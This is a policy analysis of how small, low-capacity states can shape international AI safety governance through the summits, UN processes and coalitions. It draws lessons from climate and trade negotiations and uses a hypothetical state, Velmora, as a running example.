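Britain hosted the first summit, the AI Safety Summit, in November 2023 and focused it on the dangers of the most advanced systems. South Korea added innovation and inclusion to the agenda in May 2024, and also got leading companies to promise safety frameworks. France's AI Action Summit in February 2025 had separate tracks on subjects such as culture and the future of work. India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, with "People, Planet, and Progress" as its guiding principles, according to the United Nations' *News and Resources* page.

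Some safety campaigners see this as a defeat. A 2026 Change.org petition, *The UK Must Lead on AI Safety at Global Summits*, blames economic interests for displacing safety at meetings meant to address it. Another reading is that most of the world finally got to discuss what it cares about.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) recommended keeping safety central to the summits by splitting them into two tracks, because no other forum was dedicated to the most capable systems. A core group would handle the governance of advanced AI, set its own agenda and choose future hosts. It would include the leading companies and countries selected by criteria such as their AI capabilities, concentration of experts and regulations. A broader set of countries would discuss how AI could serve the public interest.

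There is a sound argument for the plan, since meetings with very broad agendas rarely settle technical questions. But it would have put nearly every low-capacity state in the track that doesn't deal with the main dangers. Velmora could have discussed AI in farming but would have had no say on incident reports, the reverse of what its cabinet wants.

The agenda had already widened under South Korea and France, both rich countries with AI industries to promote, before India brought developing countries' concerns forward. This order of events doesn't support the idea that developing countries pushed safety out. The results of India's effort included a call for a fund that still has no money and a voluntary promise by developers to test their models in more languages. Safety lost its place in the summit's title, but developing countries gained attention and promises rather than control of the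 agenda.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

Unlike the summits, the UN Global Dialogue has a mandate from the General Assembly, but it received no new money from the UN's regular budget (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). In October 2025 the President of the General Assembly appointed the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, as its co-chairs.

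Co-chairs from El Salvador and another small country controlled several of the steps in the table. They held consultations online, in person and in writing in the months before the meeting. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, according to *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026). Civil society groups sent more of these suggestions than any other kind of participant, so the figure doesn't show how many African or Asian ministries wrote in.

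The first Global Dialogue on AI governance had four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI, gaps in access and capacity, safety and trustworthiness, and human rights. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports that the organisers expected human rights to be discussed as part of the other themes, but participants in the consultations wanted a separate one. They got it, which suggests that written input can change a programme.

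The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place on 6 and 7 July 2026 and opened with a preliminary report from the UN's scientific panel. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and over 3,000 participants, including more than 60 ministers. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, gives higher figures of nearly 170 states and 4,200 participants. The United States either stayed away or took little part.

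Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, allAfrica reports. He can hardly have meant this literally, since UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but this was probably the first meeting that many of the 111 sent someone to specifically to discuss AI rules.

Camelli and de Mooij suggested using the first two Dialogues to build a roadmap with six annexes that governments could negotiate, starting with a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The Geneva meeting instead produced a co-chairs' summary. It identifies four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out. The table compares these areas with what developing countries wanted.

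| Position before or at the Dialogue | The four areas of convergence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The G77 wanted the capacity to shape technology | Countries need to build capacity, "not access alone" | A close match |
| Developing countries wanted more computing power, data and skills | Sustained investment is "essential" | No amount, payer or date |
| The South Centre wanted "interoperability, not uniformity" | Support for "inclusive and interoperable approaches" | Similar words, with no guarantee for national laws |
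| The G77 statement did not mention human rights | Respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system | Others put it there |

Uruguay's representative delivered the G77's statement, which warned that the next divide "will increasingly be about access to the capacity to shape technology", according to *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* (Schoemaker, 2026). Unlike the G77's statement, Uruguay's own referred to international human rights law.

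Developing countries did well on broad principles, but the summary is much less useful to a delegate with a specific request. Although safety was one of the themes, none of the four areas covers testing frontier models or reporting incidents. The most concrete safety point in them is the protection of children. A sceptical official in Velmora could reasonably say that two days in Geneva produced nothing that would get the country a telephone call after an accident.

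Aneja and Gupta think the agenda was part of the problem. They argue that the organisers, by putting opportunities and access before safety and rights, treated wider use of AI as good in itself and seldom asked who was responsible for harm. That criticism is persuasive when applied to companies. But many governments had themselves come to ask for access, and EJIL: Talk!'s contributors consider it the only recurring theme that could produce real commitments. An agenda that reflects what most delegations want has not been captured, even if the delegations are wrong.

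### Bridgetown

On 23 November 2026 Barbados, an island with fewer than 300,000 people, co-hosted a special summit on AI safety with the UN. *Barbados to host international AI safety summit* (2026), an article by the Barbadian outlet Nationnews, reported the plan on 31 October, only about three weeks earlier.

The summit grew out of Guterres's September proposal to the General Assembly for a multilateral framework on managing AI risks. President Trump told the same meeting that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Guterres had about three months left in office and needed somewhere to gather support.

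Barbados had no AI industry to offer, but its leader, Mia Mottley, was already well known for her campaign to reform development finance, and she had just demanded that every state have a part in shaping AI rules. Barbados also chairs the Climate Vulnerable Forum, a group of 77 countries. It was probably chosen more for Mottley's reputation than for anything it had done on AI. Most small states don't have a leader with that standing, so they can't simply copy the approach.

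The programme reflected both hosts' interests, with "safety" in the title and a roundtable on access, inclusion and linguistic diversity. Mottley argued that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that can't understand or regulate AI can't protect its people. Xinhua's *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026), a Chinese-language report, reports her remark and an attendance of more than 250 representatives of governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society.

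The UN had expected about 150. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), a preview by the UN's news service, listed ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts among those due to take part, in person or online. President Macron said in a video that 18 heads of state and government had signed the Paris Call, up from the nine governments on the Dutch list two weeks earlier. He wanted companies to accept its principles as a condition of access to markets. If large markets imposed that condition, a small importing country could get safer products without negotiating for them, although it would have had no say in the principles.

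The summit's organisers had not planned to negotiate a text, and no participant took on a binding duty. The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which appealed for investment in AI capacity. According to Xinhua, Mottley said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

Guterres's own call was more ambitious, but accounts differ on how much he asked for. allAfrica quotes him as asking member states to "begin discussions" on the framework. In The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), an AFP report, he asks them to "develop within the next year" a framework with independent and credible oversight. States could begin discussions quickly, but finishing a framework in a year would be very fast for the UN. The Global Digital Compact took three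 years from Guterres's first proposal to its adoption.

The UN secretary-general wants the framework to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that need it. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, lowered expectations before the summit by saying, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Gill said countries could use the framework to build their own safety systems. To show why they need to, he said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six.

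For Velmora, the most promising part of the framework is Guterres's request for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. But the framework hasn't yet reached the first step of agenda-setting. A Secretary-General can propose talks, but member states must mandate them, and as of 24 November they had not chosen Guterres's successor. The General Assembly could pass a resolution over American objections. A framework without the United States would still help buyers know what to ask for, but would have little power over most frontier developers.

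Velmora's diplomat should therefore find out who is likely to sponsor a resolution and offer them a phrase, such as "including timely notice to affected states", before they circulate a text. After that, the diplomat will have to propose the phrase as an amendment and defend it.

### The 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact

The UN adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital cooperation, in September 2024. The Compact led to the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel. It is due for review in 2027, and governments will soon decide what the review will cover.

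Schoemaker, who works at the UN's university, argues that the scope of the Compact's review could determine how large a part the UN plays in governing AI, and that almost nobody is watching this decision. The President of the General Assembly appoints co-facilitators to organise the review. If they define it narrowly, governments will record their progress on each of the Compact's own paragraphs. If they define it broadly, governments could also examine arrangements that have developed around the Compact, such as the network of AI safety institutes, the American-led group on AI supply chains called Pax Silica, and China's AI cooperation organisation, which started in July with 29 members.

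The argument for a wide review is that each of those groups decides its own membership, so a state outside them has no standing to question what they do, but it does have standing in the General Assembly. The point about standing is correct, although a UN researcher has an obvious reason to favour a larger role for the UN.

A wide review would also cost more, and governments with large missions would handle the extra meetings and documents better. The groups under examination could ignore the conclusions. Schoemaker accepts some of these objections and recommends paying for small delegations to take part, since permission to attend does little for a ministry that can't form a position. Without that money, a wide review could formally open more subjects to small states while leaving them with less influence over any of them.

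Without taking a side, Velmora's diplomat could ask the co-facilitators to include in the review's terms the question of whether warnings of serious AI incidents reach countries outside the groups that exchange them. This would take one email and perhaps an informal meeting. If the answer is no, as seems likely, Velmora will have an official UN document to quote in the next negotiation.

### Signs of agenda capture

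A few powerful participants can control an agenda without breaking any rule, and they seldom announce it. A delegate can still look for signs:

- The chair's first draft repeats whole sentences from one government's or company's earlier paper.
- Some delegations arrive with typed comments on a text that others received that morning.
- Many governments asked for a topic in writing, and the programme omits it without an explanation.
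- A closed meeting has no public list of guests, and nobody reports back from it.
- An item keeps its title while its content changes, as when a request to end cotton subsidies became advice on diversifying.
- The chair writes "some delegations" about a request that most of them made.
- The funder of the meeting also supplies the background study and most of the speakers.

Each of these can have an innocent cause. A chair may borrow one country's wording because no one else sent any, and an organiser with two days and four themes has to leave things out. The Geneva sessions on safe AI and human rights probably clashed only because the timetable was short.

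Some of the signs are easy to check. The UN posts many of the statements from the Dialogue online, so an official could count in a day how many governments asked for incident reporting and compare the number with the wording of the co-chairs' summary. If forty asked and the co-chairs wrote "some", Velmora's delegate can send them the list and ask for a different word in 2027. If only three asked, the agenda wasn't captured, and the delegate has to persuade more governments to ask.

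## Building and holding a coalition

A coalition is a group of states that agree to negotiate together on at least one subject. A chair can easily leave out a request for warning of AI incidents if only Velmora makes it, but less easily if twenty states make it in the same words. The twenty can also divide up the meetings they all need to follow. For a government with one AI official, joining a coalition is usually the cheapest way to get more staff, but the other members will expect something in return.

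### What members gain and what it costs them

Small states in a coalition benefit immediately from sharing staff. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* lists the meetings that fell within about six weeks in 2026: a G7 summit in Évian, the UN Global Dialogue and two other events in Geneva, with China's AI conference in Shanghai about to follow. One official couldn't attend them all, but five small states could each cover one and share notes.

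Extra votes matter less than people expect. Every WTO member has one vote, yet developing countries have not been able to combine theirs to outvote the rich ones (Valencia 2024). Where members decide by consensus, a coalition helps mainly by making a threat to block a deal credible. A small state that blocks a deal alone will probably give way under light diplomatic pressure, but a group of forty may hold out.

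Joining a coalition also gives small states some protection from reprisals, because a large government can punish one small state more easily than forty. The members also gain moral authority if they are clearly those most at risk.

Working as a coalition takes time, because members have to agree with each other before they can negotiate with anyone else. They also have to compromise, and Klöck and colleagues warn that a coalition's position may be rather far from what a particular member most wants. They add that delegations within a coalition are often as unequal as those outside it. If eleven members send three delegates each and a twelfth sends twenty, nearly 40% of the coalition's delegates work for one government, which will probably write most of the drafts.

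### Thirty-six delegates and seventeen meetings

If twelve small states each sent three delegates to a conference with 17 parallel meetings, as the 2014 climate talks had, each state could attend only three. If they all chose their meetings at random, together they would have someone in about 15. But unless they shared notes, each government would know about only three meetings, and nobody would speak for it in the other 14.

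If the states add a coordination meeting at eight every morning, their 36 delegates can work in pairs to cover all 17 meetings, leaving two people to write the daily summary. Each state then has someone speaking for it in 17 meetings instead of three. If every delegate attends the coordination meeting for an hour, it takes 36 person-hours a day, or the work of four and a half people. Sending one delegate per state cuts this to 12 person-hours, but the other 24 delegates then depend on a colleague's account.

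The calculation assumes that any delegate can speak for all twelve states. Where their interests differ, each state will want to send its own delegate, and if all twelve do, a single meeting takes up twelve delegates.

| Arrangement | Delegates left to share | Meetings where each state has a voice |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 0 | 3 |
| Full agreement | 36 | 17 |
| Every state attends one particular meeting itself | 24 | 17 |
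| Every state attends two such meetings | 12 | 14 |
| Every state attends three such meetings | 0 | 3 |

The coalition can take on one such meeting and still cover all the others. With a second it has to skip three meetings, and with a third it has nobody left for the other 14, so its members cover no more than they would separately. Splitting into camps does less damage. Two camps of six would have 18 delegates each and could still cover everything, though with only one person per meeting. Three camps of four could cover only 12 meetings each, and six pairs only six each.

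In practice, delegates are not interchangeable, contrary to the assumption behind the arithmetic, and a state may accept a neighbour's help even where the two disagree a little. Still, a coalition should ask its members before the conference which meetings they won't leave to anyone else. If they name three in total, the coordinator has to persuade some of them to trust a neighbour to cover at least one.

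### Choosing partners

A regional bloc, such as the African Union or the Caribbean Community, already has a secretariat and a schedule of meetings. Working through one suits a state when a forum allocates seats by region, or when the state and its neighbours already share laws or a market. But the members came together because of geography, so they may want different things from an AI agreement, and a bloc that needs every member's approval tends to take cautious positions.

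A single-issue coalition forms around one request. For example, the four African countries behind the WTO cotton initiative all put the same demand first. This type suits a state whose top request is narrow and shared by others, and it is easy to run because members can disagree about everything else. But it needs someone to start it and usually has no money.

An alliance with a large power brings staff, funds and access that small states can't supply for each other. It makes sense when the large partner wants the same result and when nothing will happen without its consent. But the partner may settle for something else once its own needs are met. A small state should therefore prefer an alliance it can leave without losing equipment or training it has come to depend on.

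### The islands and the 1.5°C limit

Fourteen small states met in the Maldives in November 1989 to discuss rising seas. Island governments formed the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) a year later at a climate conference in Geneva, just before talks on the UN climate convention began. Vanuatu's UN ambassador, Robert Van Lierop, became the alliance's first chair and also co-chaired one of the two working groups that drafted the convention.

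The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) now has 39 members, ranging from tiny atoll states to Guyana, on the South American mainland, and wealthy Singapore. It has no founding treaty, and the chair's UN mission in New York does most of the organising. The chair assigns each negotiating subject to a coordinator from a member state, who follows it from session to session and speaks for the group. A country with two delegates can lead on one subject and rely on its partners for the others.

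The islands relied on outsiders for legal and scientific expertise. Their London lawyers sat on island delegations and drafted text, and Climate Analytics, a research institute in Berlin, later provided much of the science. With the lawyers' help, AOSIS produced the first draft of a protocol to the convention in 1994. It would have required rich countries to cut their carbon dioxide emissions to 20% below 1990 levels by 2005. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required cuts of only about 5% by 2012, so writing the first draft did not get the islands the target they wanted.

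The best-known success of the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) took seven years. By 2008 most large emitters treated 2°C of warming as the limit to aim for, although that much warming could leave some atolls uninhabitable. AOSIS called for 1.5°C, and more than 100 countries supported it by the Copenhagen conference of 2009. The leaders who wrote the Copenhagen accord chose 2°C but agreed to a review by 2015 that would consider the lower figure. The review, which had looked like a way to drop the proposal, brought scientists and negotiators together for two years. In their 2015 report, they rejected the belief that warming of up to 2°C was safe.

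At the Paris conference that December, the Marshall Islands' foreign minister, Tony de Brum, led an informal High Ambition Coalition that brought together island states, the EU and, in the last days, the United States and Brazil. This made it harder for opponents of the 1.5°C limit, above all Saudi Arabia, to claim that they spoke for developing countries. The Paris Agreement commits governments to keep warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The islands were also lucky that the large economies could support a global limit, since it didn't specify how much any one of them had to cut emissions.

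The limit has since had practical effects. At the Paris conference, governments asked the UN climate panel for a report on 1.5°C, and in 2018 the panel found that meeting the limit would mean cutting net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by about 2050. Many countries and companies then adopted that date or one close to it. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, in an opinion Vanuatu had campaigned for, treated 1.5°C as the Paris Agreement's primary temperature goal.

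Small island states have changed the standard by which courts and campaigners judge governments, but they have not prevented the warming they feared. The calendar year 2024 was the first to be more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times, and the UN Environment Programme estimated in late 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100. Forecasts were above 3°C when governments met in Paris, and cheap solar power probably explains much of the improvement.

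### Medicines and patents

The WTO's 1994 agreement on patents and other intellectual property, known as TRIPS, requires members to grant patents lasting at least twenty years in almost every field, including medicines, which dozens of countries had until then refused to patent. Companies did much of the preparatory work. In 1988, before most governments had a position, a committee of about a dozen American firms, including Pfizer and IBM, published a detailed proposal with European and Japanese business federations.

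About a dozen developing countries, including Brazil, Egypt, India, Nigeria and Tanzania, put forward their own text in the TRIPS negotiations on intellectual property in 1990. But the chair worked out the hardest points with some twenty delegations, hardly any of them African, and few poor countries had a patent specialist in Geneva. Many developing countries accepted the result in exchange for promises on textiles and farm trade. They also had to accept every agreement in the package to join the new World Trade Organization, so they could not reject the patent rules alone.

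The consequences became obvious during the AIDS epidemic. Patented HIV drugs cost over $10,000 per patient a year, but in February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version for $350. South Africa had passed a law to make medicines cheaper, and the 39 drug companies suing to stop it dropped the case that April after an international outcry.

In the same month Zimbabwe, on behalf of the African Group at the WTO, asked for a special meeting on patents and access to medicines. Zimbabwe's ambassador was chairing the WTO's intellectual property council that year, which probably helped. By September about sixty countries, including the African Group, Brazil and India, had a draft declaration ready. The United States, Switzerland, Japan, Australia and Canada supported a competing text.

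WTO ministers adopted the Doha declaration on 14 November 2001. It affirms that the patent agreement "does not and should not prevent" governments from protecting public health. It also confirms that each government may decide when to issue a compulsory licence, which lets another manufacturer make a patented drug without the owner's consent.

The political scientists John Odell and Susan Sell explain the result in *Reframing the Issue* (2006). In the 1980s the companies had persuaded Western governments to see copying as piracy. The African Group and campaigners such as Médecins Sans Frontières and Oxfam presented the same rules as a question of public health, so a minister who defended strict patents seemed to be defending avoidable deaths. Odell and Sell also stress that the coalition stayed together when the United States offered special terms to African and least developed countries,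 and kept asking for a declaration that covered everyone.

Circumstances also helped the coalition. After the failure in Seattle, rich countries badly wanted to launch a new trade round and couldn't do so without African consent. When letters containing anthrax reached American offices in October 2001, the US health secretary threatened to override the patent on an antibiotic, which made it awkward to tell Africa that an emergency didn't justify the same step. Reframing probably wouldn't have been enough without these events, but they would have done little for a group that hadn't proposed a draft text.

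The declaration mostly confirmed rights that governments already had on paper, but it helped because many had been afraid to use them. Ellen 't Hoen and colleagues later counted 176 occasions between 2001 and 2016 on which governments considered using the agreement's flexibilities, and in most cases they went ahead. A compulsory licence at home can't help countries with no drug factories, so WTO members agreed an export scheme for them in 2003. The scheme is so complicated that it has delivered medicine to only one country, Rwanda.

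### The coalition that came apart in Doha

A second group of about fourteen developing countries, the Like-Minded Group, went to Doha with a much longer list. Led by India, it had around a hundred complaints about how the existing trade agreements worked, and it refused to discuss a new round of trade talks until the rich countries had dealt with them.

Several members of the Like-Minded Group also belonged to the coalition on medicines, so the difference in outcome can't be due to a lack of skill or staff. Amrita Narlikar and Odell, who studied the group in the same volume, blame its strategy. The group offered nothing in exchange and had not agreed on its priorities, so each member cared about a different part of the list. Other governments could satisfy one member without satisfying the next. African members got a legal waiver for their trade preferences with the EU, for example, and Pakistan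 had been promised better access for its textiles. India was almost alone by the last night and gave way.

No member had a reason to hold out for the whole list of a hundred demands, though its length had seemed a strength because every member could find something in it to support. The medicines coalition had one demand, and its members had a reason to stay because leaving early would have got them less of what they wanted.

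### Two AI groupings in one summer

Two large groupings on AI formed within ten weeks of each other in 2026. One, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), is an alliance around a large power, China. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, and eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, Xinhua reported. Three days later, the country's foreign ministry said China was the first to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding members, but did not name the newest.

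The other is the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which Norway and Finland launched on 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders of 20 states and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the number as 21, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

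The WAICO column below uses the membership list in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards policy.

| | WAICO | Finnish-Norwegian call |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A treaty that sets up a Council and a Secretariat | A one-page statement, still open to other leaders |
| Named members | 37 states | 20 states and the European Commission |
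| African members | 13: Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Zambia | Kenya and South Africa |
| AOSIS members | Cuba and Dominica | Singapore |
| Least developed countries | 11 when they signed: eight of the African members, with Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar | None |
| Main aims | Building capacity, matching suppliers with buyers, supporting the UN | Testing before release, outside evaluation, shared incident reports, perhaps a new international institution |
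| Duties | Those of membership, once a state ratifies; no testing duty among the three priorities | None |
| What a low-capacity state gains | Training, contacts and a seat in a new organisation | A short text to quote in other talks |
| What it risks | Dependence on China's staff, money and standards | Lending its name to a text it did not write |

No Pacific island state joined either grouping. Nor did Barbados, despite its prominence on AI safety that autumn.

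WAICO offers more that a poor ministry can use than the Nordic call does. Starr (2026) reports in *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* that China plans 5,000 training places over five years, regional centres for applying AI, and wider access to a weather-warning system. The Nordic call asks governments to ensure that every region has access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation, but it doesn't specify how much funding to provide or who should pay.

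On safety the positions are reversed. China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an aim of developing AI in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable direction", which does not commit anyone to testing. The Nordic call is specific about testing, but Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign it. Its signers therefore govern few of the companies it is meant to restrain. The Nordic call may have helped prepare for the Paris Call in November, which five of the same governments signed, along with France, Britain and Japan.

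It is uncertain how much say small members will have in WAICO. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes a shift in Beijing's AI diplomacy from infrastructure towards reshaping global norms and institutions. India's World quotes Basu's view that China hopes to win the global South's support for a "state-centric" approach to governing technology. Starr quotes a deputy prime minister of Russia, another member, who hopes to use the organisation to promote Russian AI. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities, and says it is unclear whether they will shape common standards or adopt Chinese ones.

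A commentary in Asia Times argues for joining anyway, because countries used to following other people's rules should accept an invitation to help write some. That is reasonable if the invitation includes drafting the rules. The first working groups will be a fair test of this, because a state without an engineer to send will be only a nominal member.

Governments don't have to choose one side. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa joined both groupings, and Kazakhstan also belongs to the American-led Pax Silica. Starr reports that Indonesia's economics minister called WAICO "not necessarily at odds" with the American group. This is not new. The Bennett School (2026) studied 327 policy documents from the African Union, two Asian and Pacific groupings and the G20, and concluded that most of the world refuses to choose between Washington and Beijing. The evidence is weaker than the number of documents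 suggests, because the United States and China both belong to the G20 and to APEC, the Pacific grouping, and are unlikely to approve documents that take the other's side. But the memberships of Kazakhstan and Kenya support the same conclusion.

Velmora could do something similar with little effort. WAICO's Council can grant observer status to non-members, so Velmora could watch the organisation for a year before the government's lawyer advises on voting rules, fees and how to leave. Endorsing the Nordic call would take one letter, but the cabinet would first have to decide whether the call's passage on convening states when AI crosses "capability thresholds" conflicts with its own order to stay silent on training limits. The call also mentions "shared reporting of serious safety incidents" without specifying who would receive the reports. Velmora's diplomat should ask Norway and Finland about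 this before the minister signs, when the two countries have the most reason to give a helpful answer.

### The African Union, the Group of 77 and the islands

The African Union has the strongest institutions of any bloc of mostly low-capacity states, and its own seat in the G20. Smaller African governments will probably be able to join the talks on Britain's Manchester Compact only through the African Union. The bloc also has an agreed text on AI, the continental strategy that its Executive Council endorsed in July 2024. Okolo and Raji describe the strategy as non-binding guidance that was written with the help of dozens of experts and could lead to a binding regional instrument.

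The strategy would be of limited use to a negotiator on frontier safety. It covers four groups of risks: environmental harm, such as electronic waste and data centres' use of water; system-level problems, such as bias and weak data protection; structural risks, namely unemployment, intellectual property, gender equality and unequal access; and threats to African values, including misinformation. These are serious concerns, and some hardly appear in European or American texts. But the strategy doesn't set out what the Union's delegate should ask for when an AI agent breaks into a ministry's database. African governments will have to agree on a position on such incidents before they can get it into the Manchester Compact.

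The Group of 77 has well over a hundred members and usually negotiates alongside China. At the first UN Dialogue it spoke effectively for capacity-building, on which nearly all its members agree. They disagree about safety, as the September speeches by Argentina and Barbados showed.

The Group of 77 has split in public before. At the 2009 climate talks in Copenhagen, Tuvalu asked for negotiations on a binding protocol that would eventually cover large developing countries as well as rich ones. Other island states and several African states supported Tuvalu, while China, India and Saudi Arabia opposed it. The group could split again over testing frontier models, since China has companies that build them and most members don't. A small state should use the group to ask for money and training, and seek support for a specific safety rule elsewhere.

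No island-state bloc negotiates on AI. The closest equivalent is the Forum of Small States, an informal UN group of more than 100 countries that Singapore started in 1992. Singapore and Rwanda produced an AI handbook for its members in 2024. The handbook lets officials learn from each other, but the forum doesn't take joint positions in negotiations. The Climate Vulnerable Forum, which Barbados chairs, has the members and the moral authority to take a joint position on AI, but it was set up to work on climate change.

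### Why AI has no AOSIS

Small island states had their coalition running about a year after their first conference on rising seas. Three years have passed since the first AI summit, so lack of time doesn't explain why low-capacity states have no similar coalition on AI safety.

A better explanation is that a map shows which countries the sea will flood, but nothing comparable shows which countries AI will harm most. Velmora fears for its payment network. Another small state may worry about an election, or about a model that gives dangerous answers in its language, and a third may not have thought about the risks. Governments that can't tell whether they are among the most exposed have little reason to form a coalition on that basis. The islands could also campaign for a specific number, and scientists could say what would happen above and below it. AI negotiators have no agreed measure of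 danger that a minister could put in a slogan.

AOSIS could concentrate on one set of negotiations that included every state and decided by consensus. AI rules come from summits, standards committees, company policies and clubs, so a coalition may win a sentence in one of them while the decision is made in another. Large powers are also offering training and computing to states one at a time, which makes joining a coalition of poor states seem less rewarding.

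A smaller coalition with a narrower aim is still possible. Almost any state without a frontier developer would benefit from a prompt warning when an AI incident affects its systems, whatever it thinks about open models or limits on training. A request for such warnings is easy to explain to a journalist after an incident like the one in Australia. Unlike the Like-Minded Group's list, it can also survive disagreement on everything else.

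Velmora's diplomat could start with two or three colleagues in New York, at least one of them from a region with a seat in the G20. They would need to agree on one sentence to propose and one fallback. They would also need a coordinator who stays in post for two years and a lawyer who is not paid by any AI developer. Members should promise to tell the others before they accept a separate offer. Twelve states would be enough to begin if their ministers approve the sentence. Without that approval, the group would break up as soon as a capital objected.

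## Bargaining over the text under pressure

Suppose Velmora and twenty other small states have agreed on one sentence requiring notice of serious AI incidents within 72 hours. The current draft omits it, and a large government with several AI developers wants to keep it out. Some of the twenty-one states depend on that government for aid, visas or trade. The group still has several options, nearly all of which weak states have tried in trade and climate talks.

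### Seven moves

| Move | When it works | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Offer exact wording early | The drafter has nothing on the point yet | A lawyer's time; opponents get longer to prepare |
| Link the request to another issue | The other side needs something the group can withhold | Both issues may stall |
| Ask for lighter duties or more time | The rule is sound but the ministry can't carry it out yet | The state has less standing to demand strict duties for others |
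| Withhold consensus | The others need everyone's consent and can't go elsewhere | Blame, and perhaps punishment |
| Walk out | The others need the group back and the press is watching | Nobody speaks for the group while it is outside |
| Abstain | The state dislikes both outcomes, or fears both camps | It gives up any chance of deciding the result |
| Sign with a reservation | The treaty allows it | Other parties may exempt themselves too |

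Small states' trade negotiators used only a few of these tactics. *Manoeuvring at the Margins*, the Oxford and Commonwealth study, found that they relied heavily on coalitions and on arguments for lighter treatment of poor countries. Most duties in an AI safety agreement would fall on developers and their home governments, so lighter treatment would do little for Velmora. It would spare the country some paperwork but wouldn't get it a warning.

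A reservation is a formal statement that exempts a state from part of a treaty it joins. The Council of Europe's AI convention allows only one kind, for federal states. Elsewhere, a government can attach a statement of its views, which takes almost no effort and has no legal force but can help in the next round of negotiations.

Withholding consensus lets one delegate block an agreement, but it gives less leverage when powerful states can negotiate elsewhere. Shadlen (2009), in *Resources, Rules and International Political Economy*, argues that developing countries can block rich countries' proposals at the WTO, and asks why they couldn't do so in the Uruguay Round that created it. One reason is that the United States and the European Community could leave the old trade agreement and start again under the new one. A government that refused to follow would have lost its guaranteed access to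 their markets. A veto in the UN's AI talks would have the same weakness, because the states with frontier developers could move the negotiations to a forum with limited membership.

### Where bargaining power comes from

Peter Drahos, a scholar of intellectual property, listed four sources of bargaining power in *When the Weak Bargain with the Strong* (2003). A state has market power if others want to sell to its consumers. It has commercial intelligence if its officials and companies can find out what a rule would do and what the other side needs. It gains power by enrolling others, which means bringing governments, companies or campaigners to its side. The fourth source is domestic institutions that turn the other three into a negotiating position.

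Velmora will never have much market power, and the developers will always know more about their own models. It can still improve the other two items on Drahos's list. The African states that won the Doha declaration on medicines, for example, had little market power but recruited campaigners and Brazil as allies. Drahos was writing about trade, where members rarely vote, so an analysis of a body that does vote must add voting rules to his list.

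Many negotiators think they have less power than this. One told the Oxford and Commonwealth researchers, "We are not trying to influence negotiations", and called the idea unrealistic. Small-state negotiators spoke at length about their fear of losing aid or trade, and about intimidation in the negotiating room. Focus on the Global South's *Power Politics in the WTO* (2003) quotes Uganda's ambassador Nathan Irumba, who represented the LDCs at the WTO, complaining of pressure to accept "rules we don't need and can't afford".

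These accounts record what negotiators feared, but they don't show how often large states carried out a threat. The more hopeful negotiators in *Manoeuvring at the Margins* tended to come from countries with clear interests and a worked-out strategy, but their confidence might instead have come from earlier successes or from having fewer enemies. One interviewee advised, "Get yourself around the wall, don't try and go over it." This meant finding allies inside powerful states and approaching their politicians before the talks. Emily Jones, who co-wrote the study, later turned its lessons into a handbook. According to the University of Oxford's *Small states, big deals*, one lesson was that pretending small states are equal players doesn't help.

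### Cancún, 2003

When WTO ministers met in Cancún in September 2003, the EU, Japan and South Korea wanted negotiations on four new subjects: investment, competition, government purchasing and customs procedures. A large group of African, Caribbean, Pacific and least developed countries refused. Many of them had too few officials for the talks already under way, and they feared obligations that would be expensive to carry out.

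On 13 September the chair, Mexico's foreign minister Luis Ernesto Derbez, circulated a draft that would have opened talks on some of the four issues anyway. The next day, in a small closed meeting, the EU offered to drop investment and competition. South Korea insisted on all four, and the African governments would not accept any. Derbez ended the conference before ministers had settled farm trade.

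In 2004 WTO members dropped three of the four subjects and kept only customs procedures, which became the subject of a 2013 treaty with easier terms for poor countries. The refusal worked because the group only had to say no, its members did so together, and the EU couldn't get the new rules without them.

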